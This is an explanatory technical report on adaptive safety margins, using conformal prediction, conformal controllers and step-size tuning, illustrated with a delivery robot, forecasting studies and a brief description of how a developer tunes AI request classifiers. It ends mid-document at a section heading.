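# Adjusting caution by observed violations: adaptive safety margins and their risks

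## What does it mean to adjust caution by observed violations?

A safety margin is extra distance, strength or strictness beyond what a system should need if everything goes as its designers expect. In engineering, the margin has traditionally been a fixed number. Engineers calculate the largest load a structure will bear, then multiply it by a safety factor or add an allowance. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson compare this practice with probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how likely failures are and size the precautions to match. They see the two approaches as complementary.

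Many automated systems adjust their safety margin while they run, based on experience. They increase it (*tightening*) after a *violation*, which is an event the margin should have prevented, and decrease it (*loosening*) after a stretch without one. For a robot, a violation might be coming too close to a person; for a forecast, it might be an outcome outside the predicted range. A *clean step* is a step with no recorded violation, even if a violation happened and nobody noticed. The letter m stands for the margin, and a larger m always means more caution.

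### Why not leave the margin fixed?

A safety margin sized for the worst case slows work the rest of the time. Factory robots that work beside people often have a protective zone around them and stop when somebody steps inside it. Designers usually size the zone for a worst case in which a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and ignore where people actually stand. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, recorded workers' positions over several shifts at two industrial sites and found that they kept mostly to a compact area in front of the workpiece. In one cell the safety distance could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres and still meet the separation requirement. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average.

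Controllers in general have the same problem. Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* that a design that withstands the largest possible disturbance may be overly cautious if large disturbances are rare. Such a design also handles disturbances with no upper limit poorly.

A margin set for typical conditions avoids excess caution, but it can become too small when conditions change. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) forecast the daily volatility of share prices with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed version of their method fell short of that target for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company. The version that widened its intervals after misses and narrowed them after hits stayed close to 90%. Gibbs and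 Candès examined twelve stocks but displayed four on which the fixed version clearly failed, so these examples don't show how often such failures occur.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, produced both failures in one experiment. They simulated a robot crossing a busy pedestrian area, using recorded video of real people, and gave its planner a single setting that ran from bold to cautious. Fixed at bold, the robot reached its goal in under 9 seconds but passed within 16 centimetres of somebody, which counted as a collision. Fixed at cautious, it stayed at least 2.27 metres from everyone but never reached its goal. When the setting changed with experience, the robot arrived in 16 to 17 seconds and kept at least 1.1 metres away. This worked only when each adjustment was large enough, and with the smallest adjustments tested the robot still collided.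 The experiment covered only one scene.

### The four parts

Every method of this kind needs a setting that controls how cautious the system is, a signal that records violations, a target rate, and a rule that adjusts the setting when the signal differs from the target. In a second experiment by Lekeufack and colleagues, a simulated robot picks items off a conveyor belt, and a faster belt brings more items but also more failed grasps. The setting is the belt's speed, the signal is the share of grasps that fail, and the target is 5%. The rule slows the belt when failures exceed the target and speeds it up when they fall below it. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the average failure rate stayed within 5%, although the controller had no information about how speed affected failures.

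The *target rate*, written ε, is the share of steps on which the operator accepts a violation. It is set above zero because a rule with a target of zero could never loosen the margin. Even a perfect record would only match that target, so every violation would raise the margin permanently.

The same parts appear in quite different systems:

| | Robot near people | Filter on requests to an AI model | Forecast interval |
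|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Distance from each person's predicted position | How far the blocking threshold reaches into harmless-looking requests | Width of the interval |
| Violation | Coming too close | A harmful request gets through | The outcome falls outside |
| Example of a target rate | 1 step in 100 | 1 harmful request in 1,000 | 1 outcome in 10 |
| Cost of too large a margin | Detours and standstills | Refusals of harmless requests | Intervals too wide to be useful |

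The forecast is the easy case, because the true value arrives every day and settles whether the interval held.

Robots that adjust their safety margins can count different events as violations. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, draw a region around each pedestrian's predicted position. The region grows when the pedestrian ends up outside it and gradually shrinks when the pedestrian repeatedly ends up inside. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, define a violation as clearance below a required distance, which is closer to what people care about, but they also use forecast errors to adjust the margin. Forecast errors provide far more data because the robot can measure them whenever it can track the people around it, even if no one comes near. Guo, Ni and colleagues prove that clearance violations can be no more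 frequent than forecast misses plus the steps on which the robot lost track of somebody or found no plan it could certify as safe.

An automatic rule can't adjust a filter's caution from the filter's own log, because the rule would need a count of harmful requests that got through, and the log lists those as harmless. Anthropic, an AI developer, runs classifiers that check requests to its Fable 5 model for dangerous content. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company explains that it deliberately sets them to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. It calls this band a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A later change, described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reduced the number of harmless biology requests that the classifiers divert to a less capable model. Anthropic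 chose these settings itself instead of leaving them to an automatic rule.

### Three techniques that recur

*Conformal prediction* uses a forecasting model's past errors to build a *prediction set*, a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one at a stated frequency. The "cone of uncertainty" on a hurricane map is a familiar example of a prediction set. In the method described by Sun (2022) in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, the model is trained on part of the data and run on the rest, and the size of each error is recorded. With 99 recorded errors and a target of 90%, the prediction set for a new case includes every outcome that would make the new error no larger than the 90th smallest of the old ones. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined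 ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it falls in the first 90 and the set contains the true outcome.

That argument holds even for a poor model, which just produces large sets. But it requires *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together must leave their joint probabilities unchanged. A financial crisis breaks that condition, so Gibbs and Candès move the cut-off after every hit or miss and treat each miss as a violation.

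The guarantee also holds only on average. Sets that are right 90% of the time overall may be right much less often in dense crowds if they are right more often on quiet streets. Sun reports a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the stated frequency for each particular case and keep the sets small enough to be useful. Covering rare events also takes more data. A 99% set needs at least 99 recorded errors, and with fewer, the method returns a set that contains every possible outcome.

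In *model predictive control*, the controller uses a model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, picks the best sequence that respects its constraints, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the system's new state. The safety margin is included as a constraint or a penalty, for instance "stay at least this far from where each pedestrian will be". If the margin is too large, there may be no acceptable plan. This can happen even when the margin is adjusted online, as Guo and colleagues saw in a rival planner. In a simulated crowd of eight people walking towards the robot, the rival averaged 102 seconds, against 39 for CoCoNav, and most of its runs timed out.

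A *chance constraint* is a limit that the system may break, but only with a stated small probability. It matters a great deal whether that probability applies to each step or to the whole run. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that constraining each moment separately does not secure the same level of safety for the whole trajectory. If a robot has a 1% chance of a violation at every step, independently of the other steps, its chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is 63%. Vogel and colleagues therefore put their limit on the entire run. A simple way to meet such a limit is to divide the permitted risk among the steps, but the requirement on each step soon becomes strict. In Sun's example, 95% confidence over 20 steps requires 99.75% confidence at each step.

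Chance constraints and target rates are easy to confuse because both might be written as "1%". A chance constraint limits the probability of a future violation, so a controller needs a model or a sample of disturbances to enforce it, while a target rate applies to the count of violations, which anyone can check afterwards.

### Caution that does not wait for violations

Some margins change constantly, even without violations. One common approach sets the margin by the forecasting model's own stated uncertainty. Sun describes a version that divides each past error by a measure of how unsure the model was, which makes the intervals wider for hard cases and narrower for easy ones. The margin can then grow before anything has gone wrong. But Sun warns that the measure may be unstable and may have little to do with how often the model actually errs. If the model is confident but wrong, the margin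 will be small when a large one is needed. Guo and colleagues make a similar objection to planners that assume a particular probability model of how people move, because the resulting safety regions may no longer be valid once conditions shift.

Another approach adjusts caution according to an estimate of the physical system. The factory robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) recalculates its stopping zone every tenth of a second. The zone's radius is the sum of how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot moves while reacting and braking, and fixed allowances for intrusion into the zone and uncertainty about the positions of the robot and the sensor. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot needs half a second to react and stop, the person's share is 0.8 metres. When the robot slows down, the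 zone shrinks at once, without first requiring a period free of violations. Production took 11% longer than it would have with no safety stops. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) likewise notes that the distance can be smaller when the calculation allows for a variable braking time and a limit on human speed. The resizing by Bajrami and colleagues also belongs here, because it drew on where workers stood, not on accidents or near misses. A safety engineer has to review each proposal before anyone applies it.

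Counting violations adds a check on the assumptions behind such calculations. If the floor is wet and the robot needs more room to brake than its designers assumed, the calculation gives the same wrong distance every time, but the number of close passes goes up. The drawback is that something has to go wrong before the count can reveal a bad assumption. Where violations are rare, a period without any can also loosen the margin before there is enough evidence that loosening it is safe.

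### The running example

For example, a delivery robot on city pavements might plan in one-second steps. At each step it predicts where everyone nearby will be and keeps at least m metres from those predicted positions, starting with m = 1. A step is a violation (v = 1) if the robot comes within half a metre of a person, and otherwise v = 0. The operator wants at most 1 step in 100 to be a violation, so ε = 0.01.

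An hour contains 3,600 steps, so the target allows 36 violations an hour, and they need not be spread out. A robot meets the target even if it commits all 36 in one crowded minute. For now, we assume that the robot detects every violation immediately and revises m after each step based only on v.

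## How does the basic rule work, and what does it guarantee?

The basic rule adds a fixed amount to the margin after every violation and takes off a much smaller fixed amount after every clean step. With m(t) and v(t) as the values of m and v at step t, the rule is

m(t+1) = m(t) + η(v(t) − ε)

The *step size* η sets how much one observation moves the margin. A violation adds η(1 − ε) to the margin, and a step without a violation subtracts ηε.

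The delivery robot has ε = 0.01. If its step size is 0.2 metres, a violation adds 0.198 metres to its margin and a clean step removes 0.002 metres. It therefore takes 99 clean steps to undo one violation, and the margin ends where it began over any stretch in which exactly 1 step in 100 is a violation.

The margin drifts at any other violation rate. Suppose the robot keeps 1 metre from everyone and commits violations on 3% of its steps. Its margin then grows by an average of 0.2 × (0.03 − 0.01) metres, or 4 millimetres, per step. If the street empties and the rate falls to 0.5%, the margin shrinks by 1 millimetre per step on average. In both cases, the margin moves towards the distance at which violations happen on 1% of steps, and the rule doesn't need that distance as an input.

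### The same rule in other notations

Gibbs and Candès introduced the rule for prediction sets in 2021 as *adaptive conformal inference*. They adjust α_t, the share of past errors that the set may leave out. A value of 0.1 gives the ordinary 90% set. A smaller α_t means a larger set, the reverse of m, so their update lowers α_t after a miss. Writing m = 1 − α_t turns their formula into the one above. The margin is then the fraction of past errors that the set must cover, so it has no physical unit.

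Lekeufack and colleagues apply the same update directly to decisions and call the result a *conformal controller*. Their setting, λ, usually increases with boldness, so m = −λ, although they reverse the sign in their experiment with the robot among pedestrians. Their version also allows partial violations, because the loss at each step can be any number from 0 to 1. A designer can therefore count brushing someone's sleeve as less serious than a collision.

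*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a third version, which directly adjusts the cut-off on the error. It needs no change of sign because a higher cut-off means a larger set.

| | Gibbs and Candès | Lekeufack and colleagues | Angelopoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, m | 1 − α_t | −λ_t | q_t |
| Violation, v | a miss | a loss between 0 and 1 | a miss |
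| Target rate, ε | α | ε | α |
| Step size, η | γ | η | η_t, which may change over time |

### Why the average comes out right

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. Over T steps with V violations, the margin rises by η for each violation and falls by ηε on every step, so

m(T+1) − m(1) = η(V − εT)

Dividing by ηT and rearranging gives the violation rate:

V/T = ε + (m(T+1) − m(1)) / (ηT)

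The observed violation rate equals the target ε plus a correction that depends only on the margin's starting and ending values. As long as the margin stays within fixed limits, the correction shrinks in proportion to 1/T and the rate approaches ε.

In effect, the margin is a running tally of violations above or below the allowance. If the robot started at 1 metre and now keeps 1.4 metres, it has committed exactly two more violations than its target allowed (0.4 divided by 0.2), no matter how long it has been running.

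The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data arise, because the equation is arithmetic and involves no probability. It holds for every possible sequence of violations and clean steps, even if violations come in clusters or depend on the margin itself, as they might if pedestrians get used to the robot and stop making room for it. It also holds if someone who knows the rule chooses the worst moments to step in front of the robot. The guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes exchangeability.

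The rule can also be described as *online gradient descent*, a standard learning method that moves a setting a little after each observation in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. Here the loss penalises a cut-off for being too high or too low, weighted so that the target share of outcomes exceeds the best fixed cut-off. Theory for such methods usually bounds the *regret*, which is how much more loss the method accumulates than the best fixed setting chosen in hindsight. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that, on arbitrary data, low regret does not guarantee the right violation rate. The rule achieves that rate because its final margin is bounded, so a designer who swaps in a different learning method with equally good regret may lose the guarantee.

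### The assumption that remains

The margin stays within limits only if enough caution prevents violations. If people brush past the delivery robot on 2% of steps whatever it does, the margin grows without limit, by an average of 2 millimetres per step, or 7.2 metres an hour. The equation still holds, but the correction stays at one percentage point and the violation rate stays at 2%.

Prediction sets satisfy the assumption automatically. When α_t drops below zero, Gibbs and Candès have the method return the set of all possible outcomes, which cannot miss, so the next update has to make the set smaller. When α_t rises above 1, the method returns the empty set, which always misses, and the next update makes it larger. One update moves α_t by less than γ, so it can never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Their bound follows at once:

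|V/T − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (γT)

In the paper's stock market example, the target is 10% misses, α_1 is 0.1 and γ is 0.005, so the right-hand side is 181/T. Over 5,000 trading days, about twenty years, the miss rate can therefore differ from the target by up to 3.6 percentage points. Nearly all of that slack is for having fewer misses than the target, which is harmless. The starting level of 0.1 is close to the cautious end of the range, so the number of misses can exceed the allowance by at most 21 (0.105 divided by 0.005), or 0.4 percentage points over the same period.

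Gibbs and Candès think a better argument could not tighten the bound much unless the designer knows a good starting level. They work through a simple case in which the right level stays the same and the update follows its average course. The total excess of misses then approaches the distance between the starting level and the right one, divided by the step size. If the robot starts with a margin of 1 metre and the right margin is 1.5 metres, it will commit about 2.5 violations beyond the allowance as it adjusts.

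A robot or a conveyor belt has no equivalent of the set of all outcomes. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that the system is *eventually safe*. This means that there is a cautious setting, m_safe, and a number of steps, K, such that whenever the margin stays at or above m_safe for K steps, the average violation rate over those steps is no higher than the target, whatever else happens. The K steps allow for inertia, since a moving robot may need several seconds to open up a gap. Earlier proofs, including the one for adaptive conformal inference, assumed K = 1.

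To see why this is enough, consider how the margin could ever climb past m_safe + Kη. It moves by less than η per step, so it would have to spend the previous K steps above m_safe. But over those K steps the violation rate was no higher than ε, so the margin could not have ended higher than it began. The margin therefore never passes that limit, and substituting the limit into the equation for the rate gives their bound:

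V/T ≤ ε + ((m_safe − m(1))/η + K) / T

This form of the bound requires a starting margin no more than one step size above m_safe, though Lekeufack and colleagues show that the rate approaches the target without that condition too. Unlike the bound for prediction sets, this bound limits the violation rate only from above. A robot on an empty pavement commits no violations at any margin, so its margin can keep falling while its violation rate stays below ε indefinitely.

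Eventual safety is a stronger condition than its name suggests when the target is low. With ε = 0.01, a single violation in fewer than 100 steps puts the average above the target, so for any K below 100 the cautious setting must prevent all violations. A K of 100 allows one violation but adds 100 to the number of excess violations the bound permits. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe setting may not exist for decisions in general, and that establishing one requires knowledge of the particular system.

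There is good reason to doubt this on a pavement, since anybody can walk up to a robot that is standing still. One remedy is to count an approach as a violation only if the robot was moving. Standing still is then safe by definition, but this definition ignores cases in which a stationary robot is in the way.

### The robot's first thousand steps

If violations are impossible whenever the delivery robot's margin is 2 metres or more, then m_safe is 2 metres and K is 1 in the terms above. The margin is then highest after a violation that occurs when it is just under 2 metres, which raises it to just under 2.198 metres. The robot starts at 1 metre, so the excess over the allowance is always less than 1.198/0.2, or 5.99 violations. Over 1,000 steps, the violation rate is at most 0.01 + 5.99/1,000, or 1.6%. The formula from Lekeufack and colleagues has 6 in place of 5.99 and gives the same figure.

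| Steps | Violations the target allows | Most that can occur | Bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 3,600 (one hour) | 36 | 41 | 1.2% |
| 36,000 (ten hours) | 360 | 365 | 1.02% |

The possible excess doesn't grow, however long the robot runs, but all of it can come at the start. The guarantee therefore allows a robot to crowd somebody for its first six seconds on the street. If the first six steps are all violations, the margin rises to 1.198, 1.396, 1.594, 1.792, 1.99 and then 2.188 metres, passing 2 metres only on the sixth. The next 95 steps are then certain to be clean.

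A more cautious start removes most of this excess. A robot that starts with a 2-metre margin can never exceed its allowance by as much as one violation, though it will make unnecessary detours while the margin shrinks at 2 millimetres a second. A larger step size also lowers the bound but makes the margin swing more widely.

### What an average leaves open

A system can have the right average and still behave badly on every step. A forecaster who wants ranges that are right 90% of the time could announce an unlimited range on nine days out of ten and an empty range on the tenth. The unlimited ranges always contain the outcome and the empty one never does, so she is right exactly 90% of the time, but her ranges give no useful information about the weather. Similarly, the delivery robot could keep 2 metres from everyone for 99 steps and run into somebody on the hundredth. Bastani, Gupta and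 colleagues (2022) describe the forecasting trick in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* and call it "cheating". *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses it as a baseline, the Trivial Predictor, which spaces out its unlimited ranges as evenly as possible and matches the target rate exactly at the end of every cycle.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the sets. Principato and Stoltz (2025), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, point out that adaptive conformal inference and its extensions generally lack any guarantee on size, even though size determines whether a set is useful. Similarly, the rule gives no guarantee about how long a robot's trips take.

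Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, propose a measure that detects this trick. They take the size of the gap between the chance of a hit and the target at each step, and add up these gaps. On the forecaster's nine unlimited days, the chance of a hit is 100%, which is 10 points too high. On the empty day it is zero, which is 90 points too low. Her overall average is exactly on target, but the average daily gap is 18 points. A small average gap implies that the overall average is close to the target. Liang and colleagues prove that the reverse is false, using a method that produces only empty and unlimited sets.

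Keeping the gap small at each step requires assumptions about the data. Liang and colleagues assume that observations are independent, although their distribution may drift or jump, and their method restarts its calibration whenever recent misses stray too far from the target. Gibbs and Candès prove a similar result for their own rule, but only for data whose behaviour depends on a hidden state that changes randomly and by small amounts. They acknowledge that their long-run result gives no information about a single step.

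As with ordinary conformal prediction, few violations on quiet streets can offset many on crowded ones. A delivery robot that spends a tenth of its time in crowds can meet its 1% target with violations on 10% of the crowded steps and none elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues showed this effect in twenty years of share prices. They added random noise to the returns on every second day, every third day, and so on up to every twentieth, so days that belonged to several of these groups were much noisier than others. Adaptive conformal inference came very close to 90% coverage over all days because quiet days made up for shortfalls in most of the groups, in some cases of 10 to 20 percentage points.

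Ramalingam and colleagues extend the rule to groups by giving each group its own adjustable number and setting the cut-off on each step to the sum of the numbers for all the groups that apply. A delivery robot might have one number for crowds and another for darkness, and a step in a crowd after dark would use and update both. They prove that the excess of misses within each group grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so the miss rate approaches the target in any group that comes up regularly. However, the designer has to choose the groups in advance, and the robot must be able to tell which ones apply before it acts.

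Even this does little for an individual person. The robot might predict one wheelchair user's movements badly and be near her on 1 step in 200. All of those steps could be violations without bringing the average above 1%. Giving her a group of her own would protect her eventually, if the robot could recognise her and met her often. A stranger who passes the robot once, for ten seconds, would get no such protection, because the guarantee holds only over the long run.

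### Does the rule learn the right margin or just correct its mistakes?

Bastani and colleagues argue that adaptive conformal inference can unintentionally behave much like the forecaster who deliberately alternates between everything and nothing. Because it reacts only to hits and misses, it may reach 90% coverage with intervals that are too wide for a while and then too narrow, without ever finding the right width.

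They demonstrated this with an artificial sequence of 5,283 errors, each slightly larger than the one before, rising from 0 to 0.5. Adaptive conformal inference sets its cut-off from past errors, and on this sequence every new error was larger than all the old ones. Only the widest possible interval was therefore certain to contain the outcome. The method used that interval most of the time, with an occasional narrower one that missed the outcome. Its intervals averaged 1.839 in width out of a possible 2, while intervals just wide enough to contain the outcome would have averaged 0.5. A method that Bastani and colleagues designed to avoid the problem averaged 0.526.

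The sequence is extreme, and the result depends heavily on how adaptive conformal inference defines its margin. A rule that moves the cut-off itself, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do, is not restricted to past errors and could have followed the rise. With a step size of 0.005, it would have missed about 11.9% of the time according to the equation for the violation rate (the cut-off has to rise by 0.5 in total, which takes 100 extra misses), and its intervals would have stayed close to the width they needed. On the original share prices, without added noise or reordering, Bastani and colleagues found little difference in overall coverage between adaptive conformal inference and their own method, although the cut-offs of adaptive conformal inference fluctuated more.

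Their proposed standard, *threshold calibration*, requires the right violation rate at each level of the margin, counting only the steps on which the system used that level. The cheating forecaster fails because she is always right when her range is unlimited and never right when it is empty. For the delivery robot, the standard would require violations on about 1% of the steps with a margin near 1 metre and about 1% of the steps with a margin near 1.5 metres.

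Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, accept that the criticism is natural, and they tested for the problem in their stock market data. They sorted the trading days by the value of α_t in use and measured coverage within each band. If the method were only reacting to past mistakes, coverage would be above 90% in the bands with wide sets and below 90% in the bands with narrow ones. Instead, coverage was almost exactly 90% in a large majority of the bands, and the error bars included 90% for nearly all of the rest.

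This is good evidence against the criticism for that data, but it isn't conclusive for the basic rule, because Gibbs and Candès tested a newer method. That method runs eight copies of the rule with different step sizes and combines them according to their recent performance. In the form they recommend, it no longer has the exact long-run guarantee, and they report small departures from the target rate. The main test also used errors scaled by the forecast volatility, which keeps the right level fairly steady, although they report similar results for unscaled errors. They also criticize the alternative from Bastani and colleagues for giving old data so much weight that it hardly responds to change, and report that it often did no better than a fixed setting on the share prices.

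The basic rule, with its constant step size, can never settle completely. Even if the robot found a margin at which the risk was exactly 1% per step, the next update would change the margin by 2 millimetres or by nearly 20 centimetres. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a stronger result for prediction sets. Even if the distribution of the data never changes, a constant step size produces infinitely many sets that have no chance of containing the outcome and infinitely many that are certain to contain it. Their theorem doesn't give a frequency, and such sets could be very rare when the steps are small.

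*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that the guarantee itself causes some of this instability. A robot with a risk of exactly 1% on every step, independent of all the others, would commit about 36 violations in an hour, give or take 6, by chance. Over ten hours the typical deviation would be about 19. The basic rule always keeps the number of violations less than 6 above what a 1% rate would give. After a run of bad luck, it has to reduce the excess by making the robot more cautious than a 1% risk requires.

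Gui and colleagues prove that every method faces this trade-off. They consider guarantees that the gap between the observed rate and the target shrinks at least as fast as T^−β. A larger β means a stricter guarantee. For β up to 1/2, the guarantee allows for ordinary random variation, and on stable data a method can be about as accurate at each step as conformal prediction without any long-run guarantee. For β above 1/2, a method cannot be that accurate, and its total disagreement with an ideal forecaster who knows the true probabilities grows at least in proportion to T^β. The basic rule has β = 1, the strictest case, so its average disagreement per step never shrinks to zero, even on stable data.

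The paper also gives a method that achieves the best possible rate of growth. It uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the next outcome could push the count of misses outside its allowed range. It returns the set of all outcomes when the count is close to the upper limit, and the empty set, which forces a miss, when the count is close to the lower limit. In simulations of 250,000 steps, it accumulated less disagreement with the ideal forecaster than adaptive conformal inference with shrinking step sizes did, under the same guarantee.

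A robot should not force a violation because it has had too few. Gui and colleagues also cover guarantees that set separate limits on too many and too few violations, where the looser limit determines how much per-step accuracy is lost. A system that only has to avoid too many violations can therefore cap them strictly and still match the per-step accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction on stable data.

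## How fast should caution move?

The step size η sets how quickly the safety margin changes. A small η leaves the margin too small for a long time after conditions become more dangerous, while a large η makes it grow too much after violations that were just bad luck, which reduces the system's performance.

Suppose a school lets out and the pavement around the delivery robot suddenly fills. A margin of 1 metre used to keep the risk at 1% per step. Now the risk is 10% at 1 metre and falls by the same proportion with each extra centimetre, reaching 1% at 1.5 metres. The table compares the step size used so far with one a tenth as large, assuming the margin follows its average course.

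| | η = 0.2 metres | η = 0.02 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Margin added by one violation | 19.8 cm | 2 cm |
| Time until the risk falls from 10% to 2% | about 1 minute | about 11 minutes |
| Violations during that time | 2 or 3 | about 24 |
| Typical swing of the margin once it settles | 15 cm | 5 cm |
| Clean time needed to remove 50 cm | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |

Besides reducing smoothness, the swings increase the average distance the robot must keep. A margin that is 15 centimetres too small adds more risk than one 15 centimetres too large removes, so a swinging margin has to be larger on average than a steady one to reach the same violation rate. Here the larger step adds about 5 centimetres.

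Gibbs and Candès found that the best step size is proportional to how fast the right margin changes, which nobody knows in advance. The violation rate can't be used to find the best step size, because the rule steers that rate towards its target with any step size. *AdaptiveConformal* (Susmann, Chambaz and Josse, 2023) measures the swinging by *path length*, the sum of all changes in interval width from one step to the next. In the paper's example, larger steps greatly increased the path length while coverage stayed near its 80% target.

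### Running several step sizes at once

Gibbs and Candès call their eight-copy method, which they also tested on share prices, *dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference* (DtACI). It gives the copies step sizes of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 0.128. Each copy keeps its own margin and updates it according to whether that margin would have led to a miss. The margin in use is a weighted average of the eight. After each outcome, the method updates the weights as follows:

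1. It works out the margin that would have been just large enough.
2. It charges each copy a loss of (1 − ε) times its shortfall if its margin was too small, or ε times its surplus if its margin was too large.
3. It multiplies each copy's weight by exp(−κ × loss), then takes 0.1% of the total weight and shares it equally among the copies.

The constant κ is √(3/L) × √((log(8L) + 2) / (ε²(1 − ε)²)), where L is the number of steps over which the method should perform well. Gibbs and Candès use L = 500, which makes κ about 2.8 for a 10% target. A copy whose margin was 0.1 too small then loses 22% of its weight relative to one that was exactly right. The shared 0.1%, which is 1/(2L), keeps every copy available in case conditions change.

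AgACI, an earlier method, also combines copies but gives old and recent performance similar importance. In simulated data whose average made small jumps, then large ones, then small ones again, AgACI was slow to increase its step size and never reduced it afterwards. DtACI increased its step size sooner and reduced it when the jumps became small again. When the data's distribution never changed, DtACI did slightly worse than AgACI because it cannot reduce its step size to zero.

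DtACI also needs more information than the basic rule does. A forecaster can always work out how wide yesterday's interval should have been. But if someone brushes past a robot set to keep 1 metre away, the robot can't determine whether 1.3 metres would have prevented the contact. DtACI is therefore better suited to margins that respond to forecast errors than to those that respond to physical violations.

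### Adding accumulated error and a forecast

*PID control*, a standard method in engineering, corrects a setting using the current error, the accumulated error and the error's expected change. (The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative.) Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, apply it to prediction sets. In this report's notation, the margin is

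m(t+1) = b(t+1) + K tan(E(t) log t / (Ct)) + f(t+1)

Here b follows the basic rule, E(t) is the number of violations so far minus the number allowed, and f is a second model's forecast of the next error. K and C are constants. The step size for b is usually a tenth of the largest recent error, so it adjusts to the scale of the data. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) gives a version that uses the gap between the largest and smallest recent errors instead.

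The tangent makes the correction mild for a small excess and extreme for a large one. With K = 1 metre and C = 0.1, an excess of 6 violations after an hour adds 14 centimetres to the robot's margin, an excess of 30 adds 81 centimetres, and an excess of 60 adds 4.8 metres. At 70 the margin is infinite. But after ten hours, an excess of 6 adds less than 2 centimetres, because the excess is measured relative to the length of the whole history. Angelopoulos and his co-authors saw a related weakness in forecasts of Google's share price. The accumulated-error term steadied coverage for most of the nine years, but coverage fluctuated more towards the end. They suggest counting only recent errors.

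The forecast term can widen the margin before any violation occurs. In late 2020 and early 2021, COVID-19 deaths in California fell outside the official American forecast ranges in 8 weeks out of 10, although the ranges should have contained them 80% of the time. With the PID version, whose second model learned from errors in all fifty states, deaths fell outside the range in only 3. The official ranges were right 82% of the time over the full two years, so their average did not reveal this failure. The PID ranges were right 86% of the time but were 37% wider on average. If the errors follow no predictable pattern, the forecast term only adds noise, and Angelopoulos and his co-authors found cases where it made the prediction sets less stable.

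*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with the previous one. Its method, PID-Expert, runs 343 PID controllers with different constants and weights them by their interval widths and misses. In one test, all 343 controllers had coverage between 90.1% and 90.9%, but their interval widths differed, which confirms that the violation rate is little help in choosing the constants.

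They also compared the methods on simulated data like that of Gibbs and Candès, with a 90% target and 100 runs. The table lists the average interval width and then the lowest coverage in any 500-step window.

| Data | DtACI | Conformal PID | PID-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 3.30 / 87.8% | 3.41 / 89.2% | 3.34 / 88.6% |
| Gradual drift | 5.80 / 87.0% | 5.08 / 88.8% | 4.98 / 87.3% |
| Sudden jumps | 4.53 / 86.1% | 4.26 / 88.8% | 4.17 / 87.3% |

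On the stable data, where the ideal width is 3.29, DtACI came very close and conformal PID was about 4% too wide. When the data changed, conformal PID had narrower intervals and shallower drops in coverage than DtACI. PID-Expert's intervals were slightly narrower still, but its coverage dropped somewhat more than conformal PID's in the worst windows.

### Shrinking the step over time

If conditions are stable, shrinking the steps over time can let the margin settle completely. In their paper on decaying step sizes, Angelopoulos and colleagues use steps proportional to t^(−0.6). The steps must sum to infinity so that the margin can reach the right level from any starting point, but their squares must have a finite sum so that the random swings die out. Any exponent between −1/2 and −1 meets both conditions. On stable data, the chance of a miss at each time then approaches the target. On arbitrary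 data, the average miss rate still converges to the target, but the bound on its error shrinks more slowly than with a fixed step, roughly as T^(−0.4) instead of T^(−1).

The drawback is that the margin adapts slowly when conditions change late. If the delivery robot starts with η = 0.2 metres and shrinks its step this way, a violation after an hour adds only 1.5 millimetres to its margin. If the school lets out then, the robot needs more than 340 violations to gain the extra half metre.

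Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also tested a version that returns to large steps after 10 misses or 30 hits in a row. They ran it on about 3,000 real series from the M4 forecasting competition, with a 90% target:

| Method | Coverage | Share of intervals that were infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| Shrinking step | 90.0% | 0.7% |
| Shrinking step with resets | 88.5% | 0.5% |
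| DtACI | 89.5% | 3.7% |

The resets produced the steadiest cut-offs but the lowest coverage. Their triggers would not suit the robot, because ten violations in a row is far too late a warning, and 30 clean steps in a row is normal with a 1% target.

### Guarantees over every window

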